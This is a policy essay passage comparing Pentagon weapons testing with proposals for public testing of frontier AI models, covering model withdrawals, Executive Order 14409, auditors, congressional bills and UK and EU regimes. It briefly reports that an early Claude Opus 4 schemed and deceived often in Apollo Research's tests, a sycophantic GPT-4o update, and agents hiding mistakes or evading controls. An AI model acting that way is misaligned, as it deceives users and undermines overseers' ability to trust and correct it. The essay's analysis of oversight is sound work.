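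The study did not examine test results, so it does not show how often a bad test ended a program. Of the 58 cancellations, 46 came during development, before production began. The final operational test usually comes later. McNicol's definition exaggerates this pattern because it leaves out weapons that reached the troops before officials cut the order short. Even so, a report that arrives just before full-rate production is too late to influence most decisions to cancel.

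McNicol distinguishes between how many programs the Pentagon cancels and which ones it cancels. A shrinking budget largely explains the number, while a weapon's performance is one factor in the choice. A poor test might therefore do little harm to a program while money is plentiful, then count against it years later when officials need something to cut. The Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle fits this explanation well. The Sergeant York may fit it too, since The Christian Science Monitor suggested in 1985 that a flat military budget had contributed to Weinberger's decision.

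### Tests as a way to repair

Most of the value of tests comes from faults that get fixed, so the number of cancellations is a poor measure of what tests achieve. The Bradley got a safer layout after live-fire tests, and the Osprey got new hydraulics. After the Javelin missile's first operational test, the Army considered the weapon suitable for combat, but the Pentagon's test office disagreed. The Army improved the launch unit, and another test confirmed that the changes worked. According to GAO, the office also discovered while planning that test that the Army had never written tactics for using the Javelin, so the Army wrote some.

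On this view, a cancellation late in a program often means that earlier warnings had no effect. Abba similarly says that by the time analysts in the office that caught the A-12's overrun discovered a problem, it was too late, so "our successes represented management failure". The analysts spent the following years helping program offices spot problems themselves.

Officials can also use repairs as an excuse never to stop a program. In 2010 the Navy began a three-stage plan to make the minehunting craft more reliable. By the Navy's own estimates the craft had not improved by 2015, when its reliability was 39 hours, compared with 44.4 hours when the plan started. The Aquila's managers wanted to start production before showing that most of the repairs worked.

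A program office that asks for more time should therefore say in advance how much improvement it expects and by when. Testers should then repeat the test the weapon failed, under conditions at least as hard. If the weapon still falls short, someone outside the program should have to justify spending more. Bogan and colleagues argue that canceling a program is not necessarily a failure if the government has learned something at a reasonable cost. That is a good reason to set the deadline early, when canceling the program still costs little.

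### Stopping an AI model

AI developers and the US government have delayed, narrowed or withdrawn several releases. Test results drove only some of these decisions:

| Model | What happened | Who decided | Did a test result drive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI held back the largest version from February to November 2019 | Developer | Not a failed test; OpenAI was worried about misuse |
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI withdrew it within days in April 2025 | Developer | No; the problem became clear in use |
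| Early version of Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it in May 2025 | Developer | Partly |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI postponed it in July 2025 and released it in August | Developer | No; OpenAI wanted time for more tests |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic limited it to a small number of trusted partners in 2026 | Developer | Probably |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI restricted early access to its most advanced cybersecurity functions in 2026 | Developer | Yes; it reached the Critical level |
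| Anthropic's two most advanced models | Anthropic withdrew them on June 12, 2026, and restored them on July 1 | Commerce Department | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI limited its first release in 2026 | Developer, at the government's request | Unclear |

The early version of Claude Opus 4 is the best example of a test that led to a repair. Apollo Research found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against using it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and said further training had largely dealt with the problem. The result may not have stopped a release, since Anthropic might never have planned to sell that version. But it gave the company a specific fault to fix while the model was still in training.

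Anthropic learns what a model can do in biology and cybersecurity largely through tests, so test results probably shaped its decision to restrict Claude Mythos 5. The company could also sell Fable 5 instead, so restricting Mythos 5 was much cheaper than canceling it would have been. OpenAI likewise had the previous version of GPT-4o ready when it withdrew the sycophantic update.

Stopping an AI model is easier than stopping a weapon in one respect. A developer can often fall back on an earlier model, whereas the Navy had no earlier A-12 to use. But the developer is deciding about its own product, and it could lose customers to competitors if it withholds the model. In the table, no developer's own decision permanently withheld a new model from everyone.

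The government's withdrawal of the two Anthropic models is the closest AI counterpart to a Secretary of Defense overruling a service, because someone other than the developer made the decision. None of the bills that would let the government block a dangerous model had become law, so the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology. Officials can apply these controls without showing that the technology failed a test, so the withdrawal is not evidence that either model had failed one.

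The limits on GPT-5.6 are similarly hard to interpret. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gives no obvious reason for special treatment, though officials may have worried about an ability outside software and research. Conner calls the government's approach a de facto licensing system, but a license usually comes with published conditions that an applicant can try to meet.

If officials restrict a model because of a test, they should tell the developer which result worried them and what would lift the restriction. They should also publish the general reason. Without that reason, customers cannot tell when the model returns to the market whether the developer fixed a fault, the government changed its mind, or the model never had a fault.

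## What a public testing office for frontier models would need

In the United States, no public body has a legal right to test a frontier model before its release. In 1983, Congress gave the Pentagon's test office its powers over weapons tests because the officials who bought weapons were also judging them. A developer that tests its own model has a similar conflict of interest. Copying the 1983 law would not produce a working AI testing office, because the Pentagon's office relies on conditions that do not exist in the AI industry.

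### How models differ from weapons

The Pentagon buys the weapons it tests, so it can refuse them, as it did when it left new F-35s parked at the factory. An AI testing office would not have that power, because most of a model's customers are private. Unless a law let somebody delay a release, the office would depend on the developer's cooperation. Federal agencies could decline to use an untested model, but a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere might do without their contracts.

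Delay also hurts an AI developer more than a weapons program. Six months of extra testing lengthens a 12-year weapons program by about 4 percent. If a developer releases a model every four months, the same delay would leave the tested model out of date before it passed. An AI testing office would therefore need its staff, test plans and access in place before the developer finished training.

A general-purpose model has no single mission, so an AI office could not sensibly rule on whether it is "effective". Customers can check for themselves whether it writes good code, so the office would be more useful on questions they cannot check, such as whether a determined attacker could get the model's help with a biological weapon, or whether the developer's monitoring would catch an agent that hides its mistakes.

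Customers also have little reason to ask those questions. An army that buys a faulty gun loses its own soldiers, but when a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital, patients are harmed and the software company that uses the same model loses nothing. Publishing test results works well for products that mainly harm their buyers, but it would do less here because a well-informed customer might still choose the cheaper and more dangerous model.

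Finally, military testers have their own ranges, and the contractor hands over the weapon. An AI developer, with good reason, keeps its model on its own computers, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Testers could work on those computers, but they would need to know they had the right version. The developer could compute a hash of the weights, a short code that almost certainly changes if any number in the file changes, and compute it again at release while the testers watched. Matching codes would show that the file was the same, but not that customers were getting that file or that the safeguards around it were unchanged, so the testers should also buy ordinary access after release and compare the model's answers with those from the test.

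### Thirty days at the NSA

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, created the current American arrangement for testing frontier models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

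The 30 days are a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. They run before the release to partners, not the public, so if partners have the model to themselves for a month, the government could see it two months before the public does. That is useful for finding dangerous hacking abilities early. But the developer might keep training the model during that time, and the order does not require a second review.

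The order covers only cybersecurity, so a model that could help someone make a virus but was mediocre at hacking would stay below the threshold. Developers can also decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists voluntary participation among the possible gaps in coverage, along with narrow criteria and a review too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the testing will have.

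*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, stresses that the final determination belongs to the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, rather than to a civilian body. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a guide from the law firm Cooley, contrasts the classified benchmark with the public criteria of the European Union's AI Act.

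The NSA is a reasonable choice to do the testing, because few organizations know as much about breaking into computers. But it both protects American computers and breaks into foreign ones, so it may want early access to a model for its own use as well as for safety. It should therefore not be the only agency deciding which models to examine more closely.

### Research centers as outside assessors

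The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a related objection, that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. This slightly overstates the director's role, since the order has three agencies build the benchmark together. The objection still holds because all three belong to the executive branch and the director has the final say.

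The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers as assessors. These are nonprofits that work mostly for the government under long-term agreements. The federation names MITRE's national security center, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA). Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. They already have secure buildings and technical staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when approving cloud computing services that an outside assessor has examined.

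This would be quick to set up and would remove one source of pressure, but the centers would still depend on the government. A center may hesitate to tell a long-standing client that its benchmark is bad, though the federation counts the centers' existing relationships with the agencies behind the benchmark as an advantage. The IDA center is an especially awkward choice because it has long done research for the NSA. A different part of IDA supported the Pentagon's test office until the department stopped that work in 2025, which shows how quickly a sponsor can end an assessor's role.

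A center could be more independent if a different agency paid it under a multiyear contract that the NSA could not cancel. The federation's second proposal, that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, would also help. The order contains no such criteria, so a hospital network that fails to get early access to a model cannot tell what it would have to change.

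### Auditors that the developer hires

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed a separate accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on December 3 to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and that they set January dates for control standards and reviews by their boards. Each company must also form an internal monitoring team by December 31. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that missing a deadline carries no penalty.

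Four weeks is very little time to choose an auditor, agree on access and decide what the audit should cover. A company that already works with outside evaluators could meet the deadline by renaming an existing contract. The accord could still be useful if the companies publish what their auditors are allowed to see and report.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated, which would give private evaluators a legal role. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

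The condition on payment rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but an evaluator could still fear losing the next contract over an unfavorable one. Developers could avoid this by paying into a common fund. A public office would then choose the evaluator for each model and pay it from the fund.

The bill's test for blocking a model is harder to defend. The government could act only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 2 percent chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people. That is 200 expected deaths, but a developer could argue in court that no death was imminent. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft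 would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic told Politico that the bill contains policies the company has openly advocated since June.

A high bar does protect developers from officials who block a model on a vague suspicion. But a better rule would specify how likely the harm must be as well as how large, and it would require less evidence for a short pause to run more tests than for a lasting ban.

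### Three proposals in Congress

As of December 4, 2026, Congress had three stronger proposals before it, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It contains no binding federal safety standards, and independent verification organizations would do the evaluating. An earlier version, from July, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Because that threshold is public, developers can tell in advance whether the law covers their models, which they can't do with the NSA's classified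 threshold. But it measures only training compute, so it would miss an equally dangerous model trained with less. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the July version required large developers to have an annual independent audit. A developer could release and retire several models between audits, so they are better suited to checking a company's general safety practices than any particular release.

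Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and it relies on independent verification organizations. Licensing was once less controversial, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated it in 2023. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that an earlier Senate bill took a similar approach but gave the testing to the Department of Energy. That department runs national laboratories with supercomputers and secure buildings, so it comes closest to having a test range for AI.

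The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as public use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, which would give them a reason to care about people other than their customers. Liability works less well for the largest disasters, because a bankrupt company cannot pay. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also proposes civil penalties.

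Beyond testing, the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's models may improve. Hashim and colleagues consider this the most important part of the bill because it could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also be the hardest to enforce. Within two days in November, Anthropic made two different statements about its own threshold for faster progress, and an outsider would find the pace even harder to measure than the developer would.

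Most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in the middle of 2028. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but for over a year would not have the evaluators who were supposed to supply the evidence for them.

All three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it in 1974 partly because the two jobs conflicted. An AI regulator in Commerce would need at least the right to send its findings to Congress without the Secretary's edits, a right the Pentagon's test director has.

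### Britain and the European Union

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a task force with £100 million of public money, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government set it up inside a department, without a law requiring developers to cooperate, so it began testing models under voluntary agreements. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart published joint results from pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. These reports are a good precedent for openness, but under a voluntary agreement a developer can decide when testers get access to a model and what they may do with it.

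The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives officials much more power. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk unless the developer shows otherwise. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand access, appoint independent experts to run an evaluation, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act also lets the Commission fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and scheduled that power to begin in August 2026.

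The Act does not itself require an outside evaluation before every release. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, does call for independent outside evaluators. It makes exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, and for a developer that looks for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help new ones get started. The EU therefore has a strong power to act after a release but a fairly weak check before it.

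### The designs compared

The table includes the Pentagon's test office for reference. It describes the British institute as it was first set up and the AI Act as it was adopted. Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three American bills does not cover funding or protection from dismissal, so those cells contain a dash.

| Design | Source of authority | Funding | Access | Protection from dismissal | Duty to publish | Power to stop a release |
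|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's test office | Law | Defense budget; each program pays for its own test | Any records the director needs | President must give Congress reasons | Report to Congress before full-rate production | None, but production waits for the report |
| Executive Order 14409 | President's order | Existing agency budgets | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | None | None; the benchmark is classified | None |
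| Research centers | Appointment by the Defense Department | Government contracts | Through the order's voluntary framework | None; the sponsor can end the work | Criteria for trusted partners, not results | None; agencies decide |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed law | – | Through verification organizations | – | – | Government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed law | – | Through verification organizations | – | – | Release would need approval |
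| SAFE AI Act draft | Proposed law | – | Government evaluators inside companies | – | Greater transparency from developers | Secretary of Commerce could block a model |
| UK institute | Government decision | Public money | Voluntary agreements | None in law | None, though it has published some results | None |
| EU AI Act | Law | Public money; developers pay for their own evaluations | Commission can demand it | No special protection for the AI Office | No general duty to publish test results | Commission can restrict or recall a model |

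The SAFE AI Act draft would provide the best access and one of the strongest powers to stop a release. It is also the only one of the three bills to use government evaluators, so it would need the most public money. An office with broad legal powers can still fail if its staff is cut, as happened to the Pentagon's test office in 2025. Whichever bill advances, Congress should set a minimum budget for several years and require the President to explain any dismissal of the director. It may not be able to give an executive official stronger protection from dismissal.

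### Delay, leaks and politics

Developers' most immediate and serious objection will be delay. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to hospitals as well as to hackers, so holding it back leaves some flaws unfixed. Testing earlier checkpoints would shorten the wait, but Congress would still have to decide what happens if testing isn't finished in time. The executive order lets the developer go ahead, while a licensing law might delay release indefinitely if the office is overworked. A fair compromise would be a fixed deadline that the office could extend once, for a stated reason such as an unexplained result. After that, the office would have to block the model or allow its release.

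Experts are scarce, but the office would not need many to run its tests, because only a few companies develop frontier models. Suppose five developers release four major models each a year, and each model needs ten people for six weeks. That is 1,200 weeks of work, or about 26 full-time evaluators working 46 weeks a year. The office would need more people to build the tests and follow up on incidents, but it could still be smaller than the Pentagon's test office was before the cuts. Filling the positions would be harder than creating them, because developers pay far more than the government does. Congress could allow higher salaries, and the office could borrow specialists from universities for particular tests.

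Staff who hope to work for a developer later may go easy on it now. A one- or two-year ban on joining any company they had tested would reduce this temptation, though it would also put off some good applicants. The office could lose fewer of them by paying former staff during the ban.

A central office would attract spies. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. If the office tested models on the developers' computers and didn't copy the weights, it wouldn't hold the most valuable thing to steal. It would still hold records of how testers got past each developer's safeguards, which could be nearly as dangerous if stolen. It should keep those records as briefly as possible, on computers not connected to the internet.

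A president could use the office to punish a company or reward a friend. Refusing to create the office would not remove that danger, because the Commerce Department already used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. An office with published criteria, written findings and a quick appeal to a court would be harder to misuse than export controls. This argument is weaker for a full licensing system like MONITOR's, where an official can hurt a company just by doing nothing. A licensing law should therefore let the company go to court when the office misses its deadline.

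### Drugs, aircraft and accounts

Drug approval is a closer match than defense acquisition for deciding whether a company may sell a product. Drug companies are private, they run most of their own trials, and the public bears the risk. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the trial plans and data, and a new drug cannot go on sale without its approval. Companies usually give a drug to a few dozen people before thousands, much as an AI developer can start with trusted partners. Since 1992 the FDA has charged companies fees to pay for reviewers, and in return it sets target dates for its decisions. The usual target is ten months after it accepts an application, or six for a priority drug. An AI office could adopt the fees and target dates, though it would have to decide much faster. However, the FDA approves a drug for a stated use and relies on it staying the same afterward, and neither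 condition holds for models.

Aviation is a more useful model for handling updates and accidents. An aircraft maker needs approval for significant changes to a design it has already certified, and accident investigators work for a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, so they can criticize the regulator's decisions. A similar body could investigate AI incidents. But the Federal Aviation Administration leaves a lot of the checking to manufacturers' own employees, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after new flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the regulator about that software. An AI office that relied on a developer's account of an update would risk being misled in the same way.

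Auditing is best suited to checking whether a company keeps its own promises, such as restricting who can copy its weights. Auditors sample records and interview staff, which an embedded assessor can also do. Companies pay their own auditors, as AI developers would under Anthropic's draft, and the collapse of Enron in 2001 showed that this arrangement can produce lenient audits. The next year, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors, banned them from many kinds of consulting for the companies they audit, and required the lead partner to change every five years. If Congress chooses private evaluators for AI, these rules would be a better starting point than the law on the Pentagon's test office.

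Hackers and spies will adapt to a model's safeguards after release. The three industries offer little guidance on opponents who adapt, because a disease doesn't change in response to a trial report and auditors mostly examine what has already happened. Military testers have the most experience with this, because they assign people to play the enemy and try to win.
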